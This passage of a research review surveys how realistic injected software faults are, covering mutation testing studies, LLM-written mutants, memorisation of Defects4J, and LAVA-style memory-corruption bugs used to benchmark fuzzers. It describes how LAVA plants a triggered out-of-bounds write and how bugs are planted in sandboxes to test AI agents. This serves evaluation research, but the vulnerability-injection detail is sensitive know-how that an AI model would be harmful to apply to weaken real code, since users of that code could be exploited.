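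A later replication, *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults* (Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque, 2022), used two mutation tools and an expanded version of Defects4J with 337 faults from 15 projects. It found that 80.7% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant, up from 73% in 2014, and usually both tools produced such a mutant. The faults, projects and tools had all changed since 2014, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

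Laurent and colleagues also found that the uncoupled faults usually had small fixes, and that the tools had mostly mutated the affected code without producing a matching mutant. These faults are closer to the overflow example than to a rewritten algorithm. Even a fault a few characters long can be hard to imitate if it causes failures on unusual inputs.

### Measuring the overlap between two faults

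In these experiments, a fault counts as coupled if any one of its mutants meets the criterion. To judge how well a particular mutant imitates a particular fault, researchers compare the sets of tests that fail on each. One common measure is the Ochiai coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

```
Ochiai = shared failures / √(fault's failures × mutant's failures)
```

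Suppose a real fault makes tests A and B fail, while a mutant makes A, B, C and D fail. They share two failures, so the coefficient is 2 / √(2 × 4), or about 0.71. The mutant reproduces both of the fault's test failures but also causes two more.

A mutant that makes only test A fail also scores 0.71 (1 / √(2 × 1)), although it makes too few tests fail rather than too many. Two other measures help distinguish these cases. Overlap divides the number of shared failures by the number of tests that fail on either version. Containment divides it by the number of tests that fail on the mutant, which gives the share of tests catching the mutant that also catch the fault.

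| Tests that fail on the mutant | Ochiai | Overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

High containment means that a test written to catch the mutant would probably also catch the real fault, which is what a tester wants. Someone planting a substitute for the fault would care more about overlap, because the mutant that fails only test A reproduces only half of the fault's symptoms.

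All three numbers depend on the available tests. In 80% of the cases that Just and colleagues studied, developers had supplied only one triggering test. A mutant that makes only that test fail gets a perfect score, even though it might behave very differently from the real fault on untested inputs.

### Most faults have a match, but most mutants do not

Gay and Salahirad compared individual mutants with 144 real faults from Defects4J in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023). They used 31 operators to generate 32,002 mutants, changing only the lines that the developers' fixes had changed. Under their strict definition, a mutant was strongly coupled to a fault if it made every test that exposes the fault fail for the same reasons as the fault did, and made no other test fail.

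By this standard, 74 of the 144 faults (about 51%) had at least one strongly coupled mutant. But only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to the fault whose lines they altered:

| Result for the mutant | Share of mutants |
|---|---|
| All triggering tests failed for the same reasons, and no others failed | 9.9% |
| All triggering tests failed for the same reasons, but other tests failed too | 9.0% |
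| All triggering tests failed, at least one for a different reason | 9.3% |
| Only some of the triggering tests failed | 21.4% |
| Only other tests failed | 11.4% |
| No test failed | 18.3% |
| The code did not compile | 20.6% |

One headline figure is a share of faults and the other is a share of mutants. A fault counts if just one mutant matches it well, so the share of faults can be high even when most mutants are poor matches. Laurent and colleagues found an even wider gap, with more than 80% of faults coupled to a mutant but fewer than 4% of any operator's mutants coupled to a fault.

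A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose each mutant independently has a 4% chance of being coupled to a given fault. The chance that none of the 50 mutants in a set is coupled to the fault is 0.96^50, or about 13%. The set therefore has about an 87% chance of containing at least one coupled mutant, even though each mutant has only a 4% chance of being coupled.

The share of real faults with a matching mutant matters to someone testing software, who can run all the mutants, but someone planting a flaw in a sandbox usually wants a single convincing one. A mutant picked at random from Gay and Salahirad's set would reproduce the real fault's test failures about one time in ten, or about one time in six after discarding the mutants that didn't compile or that no test caught. Even these rates apply only if the planter knows which lines the real fault was on.

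Someone planting a bug could run the triggering tests on every mutant and keep the one whose results best match the real fault's. But this requires a known real fault with its tests, and anyone who has those can restore the original bug by reversing the fix. The mutant would mainly be useful if the original bug were so well known that an AI agent might recognise it.

Choosing better mutation operators helps only a little, although some tended to produce closer matches than others. Inserting a "not" into a condition tended to do better than replacing an arithmetic operator, for example. Gay and Salahirad tried keeping only the operators with a median score of at least 4 on their ten-point scale, which removed 81% of the mutants. The share that were strongly coupled, counting those that also made other tests fail, rose from 19% to about a quarter.

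The 9.92% doesn't measure how many mutants are realistic in general, because a mutant that fails to reproduce one particular bug may still resemble a mistake another developer could have made on the same line. The figure also depends on the tool, because a single operator, which replaces a method's return value, supplied 18,679 of the 32,002 mutants. Across projects, it ranged from 0.94% in the Closure compiler to 14.4% in the Lang library. Closure checks its own intermediate results, so many of its mutants caused a large number of test failures.

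The standard is generous in another respect. If a test expects 10, the real fault returns 12 and the mutant returns 7, Gay and Salahirad count both as failing for the same reason. A test suite that reports only passes and failures can't distinguish the two, but a person or an AI agent investigating the bug would see different wrong answers and might follow different clues.

### The dispute over test-suite size

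Just and colleagues controlled for coverage when they compared generated suites, but not for the number of tests. Larger suites tend to catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two detection rates can rise together even if the mutation score measures little beyond suite size.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) studied 231 Defects4J faults and 68 faults from CoREBench, a collection of real bugs in four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 test suites of random sizes from a pool of developer-written and generated tests. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

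They attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. If a program has 1,000 mutants and only ten behave like the real fault, a suite that catches all the others but misses those ten scores 99%. A suite that catches the ten and 890 others scores only 90%, but is more likely to catch the bug.

The team's measurements fit this explanation. Half of the faults had at least one mutant with an Ochiai coefficient of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. That is much lower than Gay and Salahirad's 9.92%, probably in part because Papadakis and colleagues also mutated code outside the lines that the fixes changed. Location doesn't seem to explain the weak correlations, though, because they remained weak when the team repeated the analysis for ten faults using only mutants on or directly connected to the faulty lines.

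Suites with the highest mutation scores can be better at detecting faults even when the correlation across all suites is weak. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with randomly chosen suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites detected the fault more often, by an average of 11 percentage points for Defects4J and 46 for CoREBench. The improvement was not statistically significant for 93 of the 231 Defects4J faults and 9 of the 68 CoREBench faults.

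It is debatable whether researchers should hold test-suite size fixed. A developer who uses mutants writes another test whenever a mutant survives, so the method works partly by enlarging the suite, and fixing the size removes that part of the benefit. Holding size fixed makes more sense for someone who can use only a set number of tests and wants to know which of two suites is better.

The dispute affects only part of the 2014 study. The two suites in each of Just and colleagues' pairs differed by one test, so size can't explain much of the difference between them. Whether the extra test was new or a strengthened version of an old one also made no significant difference to the mutation score. Papadakis and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt the strong correlations among generated suites, but much less reason to doubt the 73% figure. Their finding that few mutants behave like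 the fault agrees with the later results.

### When mutants pick a different winner

Researchers also use mutants to compare testing methods, and they can end up recommending the wrong method if the mutants are a poor match for real faults. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, studied eight ways of ordering a test suite to expose faults as early as possible. They scored each method on the 357 real faults and on random samples of mutants in the same five programs.

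The methods scored about 20% higher on mutants than on real faults. Higher scores alone wouldn't affect a comparison between methods, but the ranking also changed. The same method did better on both mutants and real faults in only 16 of the 28 possible pairs. Luo and colleagues report this as a Kendall correlation of 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

Much of the disagreement comes from one method, which ranked first on mutants and last on real faults. At each step, it runs the test that covers the most code not yet covered. The rankings of the other seven methods agreed in 16 of 21 pairs. Agreement across all eight methods rose to 22 of 28 pairs when the scores took running time into account.

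Luo and colleagues suggest that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults. That would favour a method that covers new code as quickly as possible, since it would soon reach some mutants whichever part it covered first. Such a method is less useful if real faults cluster in a few complicated places. The mutants would then be misleading because of their locations, even if each one behaved like a plausible bug.

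The team also tried removing mutants that were trivial to catch or redundant. The scores went from inflated to about 3% too low, but the rankings agreed no better. The ranking on real faults is also uncertain, because the differences between methods were not statistically significant unless running time was included. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that mutants can exaggerate differences between methods than that they reliably reverse them.

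### Mutants of neural networks

A neural network learns most of its behaviour from data, so faults can enter through the training data, the training code or the finished model. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared two ways of imitating such faults, using 86 real faults from four public collections.

Pre-training mutants are made by changing the training data or code, for instance by mislabelling some examples or lowering the learning rate, and then training a new network. Post-training mutants are made by adding noise to a trained network's weights or removing a layer. Developers often make mistakes like the pre-training changes, but few would accidentally add noise to a trained network's weights.

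Training involves chance, so the same mutant may get an input wrong in one run and right in another. Ahmed and colleagues trained each version five times and recorded how often each test input exposed the fault, meaning that the correct network classified it properly and the faulty one didn't. They then calculated containment and overlap from these rates:

```
containment = sum of min(m, f) / sum of m
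overlap     = sum of min(m, f) / sum of max(m, f)
```

`m` is the mutant's rate on a given input, `f` is the real fault's rate on the same input, and each sum runs over all test inputs. If every rate is 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to the counts in the earlier table. Ahmed and colleagues call the containment measure "coupling strength".

Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in their favour. Most pre-training operators had a median coupling strength above 0.50, but their median overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25. The best post-training operators reached about 0.50 for coupling strength and stayed below 0.20 for overlap.

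A hypothetical example shows how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose a mutant misclassifies 20 images, the real fault misclassifies 50, and 12 images are in both sets. Containment is 12/20, or 0.60. Together they misclassify 58 different images, so overlap is 12/58, or about 0.21. A test that exposes the mutant has a good chance of exposing the real fault, but the mutant reproduces only 12 of the real fault's 50 errors.

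Even a coupling strength of 0.50 may reflect chance. If a real fault makes the program fail on half of all inputs, about half of the inputs that expose any unrelated mutant will also expose the fault. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs expose each fault.

The study also doesn't show whether pre-training mutants are more realistic because of when the change is made. Ahmed and colleagues used one tool for each approach, and the designers of the pre-training tool had based its operators on studies of real faults, so either the timing or the better-informed design could explain the advantage. Pre-training mutants also take longer to produce because each one requires a new round of training. Earlier studies found that they took roughly 60 to 150 times as long.

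Neither approach worked well for faults in the training data, such as duplicates, missing values and inconsistent entries. For these, the overlap between a mutant and the real fault was consistently below 0.4.

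## Mutants written by language models

Standard mutation tools couldn't recreate the fault in which a developer called `getPct` where the program needed `getCumPct`, because they had no rule linking the two methods. A language model can often guess from the names that two methods are related. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model changed `getRowCount()` to `getColumnCount()`, a mistake a developer could easily make. Mutants like this look more like real faults, but their behavior may not be any more realistic.

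### Earlier learned methods

Before chat models were available, researchers tried to learn realistic faults from data. DeepMutation learned from about 787,000 bug-fixing commits, and LEAM from a large collection of bugs and their patches. μBERT hides one token and has a small pretrained model fill the gap, so `low` in `(low + high) / 2` might become `mid`. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that takes a bug report, finds the code it probably concerns and applies common repairs in reverse. When Ojdanic and colleagues compared these approaches in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, IBIR produced a mutant that failed exactly the same tests as the real fault in 76% of cases, compared with 65% for the rule-based tool Pitest, 61% for μBERT and 10% for DeepMutation. IBIR's repair patterns were also written by hand, so tools that learned from examples had not yet outperformed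 those that used rules.

### How a model makes a mutant

*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of prompting a model. The paper's own approach, LLMut, shows the model a Java method, marks the code to change and explains that the mutants are for mutation testing. The prompt also includes six real bugs with their fixes, such as one where `return depth==0` had become `return true`, and requests about one mutant per line. LLMorpheus hides a piece of code, such as the condition of an `if`, and asks for three replacements. BugFarm uses a small model to pick out lines, then asks a large one for three faulty versions of the whole method.

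LLMut's results depended little on the exact prompt. Showing the model the whole file, or leaving out the six example bugs, changed the share of real bugs that its mutants matched by less than three percentage points.

*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a more radical approach, which alters the description of what a program should do and then produces a new implementation from the altered description. The resulting mutants could resemble the mistakes of a developer who misunderstood the task.

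The raw output then needs cleaning. A compiler rejects mutants that aren't valid code, and a text comparison removes duplicates, including unchanged copies of the original code. In a sample of 384 mutants that failed to compile, 27% called methods that didn't exist and 23% had a broken structure, such as unmatched brackets.

Equivalent mutants are harder to remove. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,437 mutants and ran the tests on them. Tests failed on 860, so those couldn't be equivalent. Two of the researchers checked the other 577 by hand, each spending about thirteen hours.

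In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) use a filter that needs fewer resources. They ask a language model to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant, and discard the mutant if the model can't do so within a set number of attempts. They applied this to rule-based mutants, but it would work on any mutant. However, it also discards genuine faults that the model couldn't expose, so the remaining faults are ones that at least one model can detect.

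### A comparison on 851 real bugs

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on 605 bugs from Defects4J and 246 from ConDefects, a collection of mistakes in programming-contest entries. They counted a bug as matched if the tests that expose it also caught at least one of the tool's mutants. They counted a mutant as coupled if at least one of the tests that caught it also exposed the bug. The language-model results in this table are for DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024:

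| Tool | Bugs matched | Mutants coupled | Average Ochiai | Did not compile | Equivalent, in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitest (rules) | 40% | 24% | 0.23 | 0% | 1 of 97 |
| Major (rules) | 67% | 39% | 0.36 | 3% | 2 of 96 |
| LEAM | 64% | 38% | 0.32 | 56% | 2 of 96 |
| μBERT | 61% | 47% | 0.29 | 74% | 3 of 94 |
| BugFarm | 59% | 48% | 0.18 | 23% | 5 of 96 |
| LLMorpheus | 69% | 52% | 0.26 | 32% | 3 of 96 |
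| LLMut | 91% | 51% | 0.60 | 22% | 6 of 96 |

The samples are too small to show whether language models produce more equivalent mutants than rules do. The models clearly produce more code that doesn't compile, but that code is easy to filter out.

LLMut's biggest advantage is that it matches more bugs. It matched 91%, compared with 67% for Major, and the gap was similar (89% to 69%) when Wang and colleagues limited every tool to the same number of mutants. But BugFarm matched fewer bugs than Major, so using a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement.

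Wang and colleagues' main claim is that language models match about 1.75 times as many real bugs as rule-based tools. But the rule-based average appears to weight each tool by its number of mutants, and Pitest produced 94% of them. Pitest also did worse in this study than in Ojdanic and colleagues', probably because Wang and colleagues kept only mutants within three lines of the bug, while Ojdanic and colleagues mutated whole classes. All the figures in the table therefore describe how well a tool imitates a fault whose location is already known.

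Individual mutants improved much less than the number of matched bugs. With equal numbers of mutants, 49% of LLMut's were coupled to the real bug and 45% of Major's. The full results suggest why the coupling rates differ at all:

| What happened when the tests ran | Major | LLMut |
|---|---|---|
| No test failed | 47.9% | 25.1% |
| Only tests unrelated to the real bug failed | 13.2% | 24.1% |
| At least one triggering test failed | 38.9% | 50.8% |
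| All the triggering tests failed, and no others (part of the row above) | 9.6% | 11.2% |

Among mutants that made some test fail, 75% of Major's were coupled to the real bug (38.9 out of 52.1), compared with 68% of LLMut's (50.8 out of 74.9). LLMut's overall coupling rate is therefore higher because fewer of its mutants go undetected. Anyone who discards undetected mutants anyway gains little from that higher rate. With either tool, only about one mutant in ten caused exactly the same test failures as the real bug.

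LLMut has a larger lead on the average Ochiai coefficient, which measures overlap in test failures. But when Wang and colleagues removed mutants at random, LLMut's average fell from 0.60 to 0.39 and Major's from 0.36 to 0.22. Random removal shouldn't lower an average by itself. Some bugs probably had no mutants left and counted as zero. If so, a tool's average depends on how many bugs it covers as well as how closely it imitates each one.

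The language models deleted code in fewer than 6% of their mutants, compared with 15% for Major, although missing code was the most common kind of fault in Duraes and Madeira's collection. They often put in a fixed value instead. Replacing a condition with `true`, for example, would look to a reader like a check that someone had oddly disabled rather than one that a developer forgot.

### More mutants or better ones

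Wang, Deng and colleagues tried to improve on LLMut with a system called SMART. It divides a method into logical chunks, looks up similar bugs among 130,000 real ones and shows them to the model as examples. The researchers also trained the model further on 13,760 mutants that were coupled to real bugs. They compared SMART with LLMut and LLMorpheus on 1,991 bugs from Defects4J and ConDefects, but did not compare it with any rule-based tool.

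SMART's real-bug detection rate, the share of bug-exposing tests that also catch at least one mutant, was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% for LLMut and 32.0% for LLMorpheus. The average Ochiai coefficient was 0.38 for SMART and 0.26 for LLMut. The coupling rates were similar, at 54.9% for SMART, 53.1% for LLMut and 52.2% for LLMorpheus.

The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, help explain this. The researchers couldn't train it further, so its version of SMART had only the chunks and the examples. On Defects4J, it compared with LLMut as follows:

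| GPT-4o on Defects4J | LLMut | SMART without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Requested mutants actually returned | 14% | 49% |
| Real-bug detection rate | 30% | 89% |
| Mutants coupled | 38% | 37% |

Most of the gain in detection seems to come from getting more usable mutants out of the model, since each mutant was no more likely to be coupled to the bug. LLMut with GPT-4o matched 90% of bugs in the earlier study, so its 30% here seems due more to a shortage of usable mutants than to unrealistic ones.

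The extra training may have improved individual mutants more. With training, SMART's coupling rate on Defects4J was two to seven percentage points higher than LLMut's for four of the five open models, but almost six points lower for the fifth. SMART also gave these four models the chunks and examples, so the training may not explain the whole increase.

### Have the models memorised the answers?

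Defects4J has been public since 2014. A model trained on one of its bugs could reproduce it from memory, which would score as a perfect imitation even if the model could not invent realistic faults.

*Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found clear signs of memorisation in an older model, codegen-multi. Given the opening lines of one repaired function, it completed the section word for word, including the comments. Asked to predict the next five tokens at points throughout the Defects4J files, it was exactly right 82% of the time. Models averaged about 47% on new Java projects, where common coding patterns make some correct guesses inevitable. Llama 3.1, a newer model, showed much weaker signs, but Defects4J was still the most familiar of the benchmarks.

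Ramos and colleagues tested only whether models had memorized the repaired files. A model writing mutants already has the repaired code in its prompt, so an unfair advantage would come from having memorized the buggy version.

Research on program repair, where models have to produce the fix, provides related evidence. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports that seven models repaired fewer bugs after the researchers transformed the code, and that the drop tended to occur alongside signs of memorisation. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), Kong and colleagues looked for a more obvious sign by checking whether a model would still produce the original patch after they had heavily mutated the code.

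For mutants, the best check for memorisation is the ConDefects bugs in the 2024 comparison, which date from March to June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. With GPT-4o, LLMut matched 92% of the Defects4J bugs and 85% of the ConDefects bugs, while Major matched 71% and 56%. LLMut's lead was therefore larger on bugs that the model couldn't have seen, which is hard to explain by memorisation. LLMorpheus with the same model fell from 76% to 50%, below Major. However, the ConDefects bugs come from contest programs, which are short and self-contained, so they differ from the Defects4J bugs in more than age.

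Wang and colleagues also counted mutants whose text exactly matched a real bug. LLMut with GPT-4o produced 63 for the 605 Defects4J bugs and 25 for the 246 ConDefects bugs, or about one for every ten bugs in each collection. The researchers are somewhat reassured that such matches need not come from memorized bugs, because Major, which has no training data, had the most matches on ConDefects, with 92.

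Major's results could also be evidence of memorisation. It had only 22 exact matches on Defects4J, so these seem to be far easier to get by chance on the contest programs in ConDefects. A model that hadn't memorised Defects4J might therefore have a lower match rate there too, but GPT-4o's rate was about the same on both. SMART's exact matches also hint at memorisation, at 1.9% to 2.6% on Defects4J and under 0.3% on ConDefects. Memorisation may well have inflated the Defects4J scores a little, but it doesn't account for LLMut's lead over Major.

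### Similar text and similar behaviour

Ojdanic and colleagues tested whether mutants that look more like a real fault also behave more like it. For each of 592 faults, they sorted the mutants into four equal groups by how closely their text resembled the faulty code. The least similar group contained a mutant that failed exactly the same tests as the fault in 55% of cases, compared with 58% for the most similar group. The average Ochiai coefficient was 0.40 for the mutants least similar in text, 0.42 for the most similar and 0.41 for mutants picked at random.

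That is strong evidence against using textual similarity to choose between small edits. It is weaker evidence about large differences, because a mutant and a real fault are usually both minor changes to the same code. Their average similarity here was about 0.95, where 1 is identical, so even the "distant" mutants were probably quite close. The study also excluded mutants that shared no failing tests with the fault, and exact copies of the fault, which behave the same way.

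Researchers found that mutants made at the same place in the code were almost identical in text but varied widely in behaviour. Someone who needs a fault with particular symptoms therefore has to run the tests, even if the edit looks convincing.

### Writing bugs that slip past the tests

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, asked models to write subtle bugs that a program's existing tests would miss. They gave each model a short Python exercise, its correct solution and those tests. The model had to look for a gap in the tests, plan a small change and reason through each test without running it before answering. A much larger hidden set of tests then checked whether the changed program was faulty.

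When five models were given the visible tests, an average of 87.7% of their mutants for one set of exercises and 79.1% for another passed those tests and failed a hidden one. When the models weren't given the tests, the rates were 12.2% and 23.0%. For a rule-based tool, the rates were 4.4% and 5.7%.

This is useful for finding missing tests, but it doesn't measure realism. Suppose the tests for the `min` function from the opening example include no negative numbers. A model could write `a < b and a >= 0`, the plausible developer's mistake in that example, or `a < b and a != -7391`, which no developer would write by accident. Both mutants pass those tests, and both would count as successes if a hidden test caught them. Kiele and colleagues ask for realistic bugs and forbid arbitrary numbers like -7391, but they score only the test results and don't compare the mutants with real faults.

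Their scoring also counts a believable mistake as a failure if an existing test catches it. Developers often make such mistakes and usually fix them before anyone else sees the code. Faults that reach users are more likely to have passed the existing tests, so mutants that evade those tests resemble these faults in that one respect.

Wang, Chen and colleagues had also tried adding the existing tests to LLMut's prompt, without asking the model to evade them. The mutants then matched slightly fewer real bugs, and the coupling rate fell by two to three points. Kiele and colleagues suspect that the tests didn't help because the model wasn't told to use them.

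## Injected vulnerabilities in fuzzing studies and security competitions

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example by sending a program a carefully chosen input. Security researchers inject vulnerabilities to compare bug-finding tools, to score competitions and, increasingly, to train models. Researchers who experimented on mutants asked whether the same tests fail on an injected fault and a real one, but security researchers mostly want to know whether tools that are good at finding injected vulnerabilities are also good at finding real ones. Much of the evidence comes from testing fuzzers on bugs that LAVA injected.

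### How LAVA adds a memory error

LAVA starts with a working C program and an ordinary input file. It labels every byte of the file, runs the program and tracks which bytes end up in which variables. For each byte, it counts the branches (points where the program chooses between two paths) that depend on it. For each variable, it counts the layers of calculation that separate it from the input.

The best bytes for LAVA's purpose decide no branches and arrive in a variable unchanged. Changing them keeps the program on the same path, so they can serve as a trigger. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small function, slightly simplified here:

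```
foo(a, b, s, d, n):
    c = a + b
    if a != 0xdeadbeef: return
    for i from 0 to n-1: c = c + s[i]
    memcpy(d, s, n + c)
```

The values `a`, `b` and `n` come straight from the input file. The function tests `a`, and `n` controls how many times the loop repeats, so changing either could change the program's path. No branch depends on `b`, so `b` is a good trigger.

LAVA then looks for a later point in the same run where a wrong value could corrupt memory. The last line of the function copies a block of data to the address `d`, and LAVA changes that address:

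```
before:  memcpy(d, s, n + c)
after:   memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n + c)
```

The comparison gives 1 if `b` equals the constant and 0 otherwise. On almost every input, the program adds zero to the address and copies the data to the right place. If `b` matches, the program adds about 1.8 billion and writes far outside the intended block.

In this example, `b` is still available when the program reaches the copy. If it weren't, LAVA would add two helper functions, `lava_set` to save the value and `lava_get` to retrieve it. Like the constant, these names would stand out to anyone reading the code.

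Finally, LAVA compiles the altered program and runs it on a copy of the input file with the trigger bytes filled in. It keeps the bug only if the program crashes, so every bug it keeps comes with an input that triggers it. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and between 9.6% and 53.2% worked, depending on the program.

The team also tried a cruder way to weaken the code. They replaced a safer text-copying function with a less safe one throughout the command-line program `bash`, and it crashed immediately.

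Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argue that LAVA bugs are realistic because a tool has to get through a lot of genuine code to reach them. They measured how far into a run the program read the trigger bytes and hit the memory error. Both events were spread over the whole run, with more near the beginning and end. But they had no measurements from real vulnerabilities to compare these with. They also expected that LAVA would never be able to inject some kinds of vulnerability, such as logic errors and cryptographic flaws.

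### Other injection tools

EvilCoder takes nearly the opposite approach to LAVA. It analyses code without running it, looks for sensitive operations and connects them to user-controlled data. According to Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation*, EvilCoder can't guarantee that the resulting bugs are real. A bug-finding tool that reports nothing may therefore be correct.

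Kashyap and colleagues' system, Bug-Injector, uses templates that each contain a piece of faulty code and the conditions under which it would fail, such as a pointer that holds no address. The system records a program's variables as it runs, searches the record for a point where those conditions hold and inserts the code there, using the program's own variable names. These bugs therefore blend in better than LAVA's. However, the published example, a faulty copy operation inserted into the search program `grep`, includes the comment "POTENTIAL FLAW", which a language model would read along with the code.

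Kashyap and colleagues also doubt that real bugs are as rarely triggered as LAVA's. They point out that Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, executes on most possible inputs. Like LAVA, the injection tool Apocalypse aims for bugs that are difficult for fuzzers.

*FIXREVERTER* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that automates a form of fix reversal. The tool searches for code that looks like a typical security fix, such as a check before a risky operation, and undoes it. The code only has to look like a fix, so the developers may never have made that mistake there. But forgetting a check is a common mistake, and removing one adds no strange constants or helper functions.

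FixReverter's main weakness is that its bugs lack variety. It recognises three patterns, which account for only 170 of 814 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, according to *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022).

### Eight fuzzers on 20 targets

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of injected and real bugs in fuzzing. Three of its five authors had also worked on LAVA. The team ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets for a total of 733,000 CPU-hours. Four targets came from LAVA-M, a collection released with LAVA. The other 16 came from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding competition that mostly used newer versions of LAVA.

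A fuzzer's score can depend heavily on how LAVA builds its triggers. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that reach new code, so it rarely produces all four bytes of a trigger at once. In the 24-hour experiments, it found 15 of 861 injected bugs.

The team then extracted the constants from each compiled program and gave them to AFL as a dictionary, a list of values to try in its inputs. With the dictionary, AFL found 655 of the 861. AFL had more runs with a dictionary than without, but a few extra runs can't explain a difference that large.

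Real vulnerabilities are triggered more often by calculations on several separate parts of the input than by one constant that is written in the program and copied directly from the input. A toolmaker could therefore make AFL look more than forty times better on LAVA bugs without improving it nearly as much on real ones. Some of the improvement would presumably carry over, because dictionaries also help fuzzers explore real software.

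Bundt and colleagues had tried to make the triggers harder by using three values from the input instead of one. For one bug in the network tool `tcpdump`, the values had to satisfy x × y − z = C, where C is a constant. The intended solution used three large numbers, but there are much easier ones:

| Values chosen | What remains to solve |
|---|---|
| x = 0 and y = 0 | −z = C |
| y = 1 and z = 0 | x = C |

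When two values are set to 0 or 1, the problem is hardly more complicated than the original LAVA trigger. Angora, a fuzzer that tracks input bytes through the program, typically found this bug in about 100 seconds. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days, probably because C was in its dictionary.

The newer bugs were still somewhat harder to find overall. The median time to find a bug was about one minute for the easier LAVA-M targets and four minutes for the easier Rode0day targets. For the harder Rode0day targets it was around three hours, well within the time testers normally allow. Bugs injected by hand were about as difficult to find as those from the improved LAVA. Apocalypse's bugs were harder to find, but there were only four of them, all in one program.

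### Why the fuzzers missed every real bug

Three of the Rode0day targets were old versions of the database SQLite, the file-identification program `file` and `tcpdump`. Besides the injected bugs, these versions contained at least 50 real ones that people had since reported publicly. The fuzzers found none of these real bugs. Bundt and colleagues conclude that injected bugs are much easier to find than real ones.

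The zero means less than it seems to, because the fuzzers could not have found many of the real bugs in these experiments. The team had inputs that triggered 35 of the 50 bugs. Of those 35, 17 were in `tcpdump` and required different command-line options from the ones the fuzzers used, so the faulty code would never have run, whatever input a fuzzer tried.

The experiments also ran without a memory checker, a tool that stops a program as soon as it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Without one, a program can corrupt its memory and keep running, so the fuzzer can miss the bug. LAVA's bugs crash the program even without a checker, but most of the real bugs needed one to be detected, so the setup favored the injected bugs.

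Leaving out `tcpdump`, 18 of the 35 real bugs remain, 14 in SQLite and four in `file`. Two of the four in `file` could be detected without a memory checker. Bundt and colleagues don't give the number for SQLite, so the fuzzers had a fair chance of finding somewhere between two and 16 real bugs. Missing all of them still suggests that the bugs were difficult to find, but it is much weaker evidence than missing all of 50.

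The team measured how close the fuzzers had come by looking at the blocks of code that each triggering input executes. In SQLite, the fuzzers had missed 34% of those blocks. In `file`, they had reached all but 13 of 1,831 and still did not find the bugs.

The team also measured how far the injected bugs were from easily reached code. They marked the jumps between blocks that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour, then counted the fewest further jumps needed to reach each bug. Of the 204 injected bugs in the three programs, 172 were at most one jump away. The two bugs in `file` that needed no memory checker were behind at least two functions outside the easily reached code.

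The pattern follows from LAVA's design. LAVA can guarantee that a bug is reachable only if it injects the bug along the path of a run it has already recorded. A bug elsewhere in the program might be more realistic, but LAVA would have no input to show that it can be triggered.

### The bugs that testing leaves behind

Real bugs may not start out so far from easily reached code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing `file` continuously for years before Bundt and colleagues ran their experiments, so most of the easy-to-find bugs in `file` were probably already gone.

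Suppose developers introduce 100 vulnerabilities, 80 near easily reached code and 20 far from it. Years of fuzzing then remove 75 of the near ones and 2 of the far ones. Of the 23 that remain, 18 (78%) are far from easily reached code, although 80% of the original vulnerabilities were near it.

Bundt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that heavy testing partly explains the distance. They add that such testing is common for software where security matters, so the surviving bugs are the ones a new fuzzer will have to find. This defence is reasonable for predicting how a fuzzer will perform on mature software, but it doesn't apply to imitating developers' recent mistakes, because fuzzing hasn't yet had time to expose the ones that are easy to find.

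The real bugs were also easier to find than the first experiments suggested, partly because those experiments were limited by the fuzzers of the time. In a later experiment on FuzzBench, a service for comparing fuzzers, improved versions of two of the same fuzzers occasionally found three of the four bugs in `file`, though neither found more than one in any 24-hour run.

None of this affects the finding that 172 of the 204 injected bugs were next to easily reached code, since that depends only on where LAVA put them. The finding is strong evidence that LAVA's choice of location is biased, but the evidence that injected bugs in general are easier than real ones is considerably weaker.

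Bundt and colleagues argue that researchers should improve bug injection instead of abandoning it, because it can produce any number of known bugs with little effort. They suggest triggers that depend on more complicated calculations, can't be solved with a fuzzing dictionary and are farther from easily reached code. They would also stop using LAVA-M and the easier Rode0day targets to compare fuzzers.

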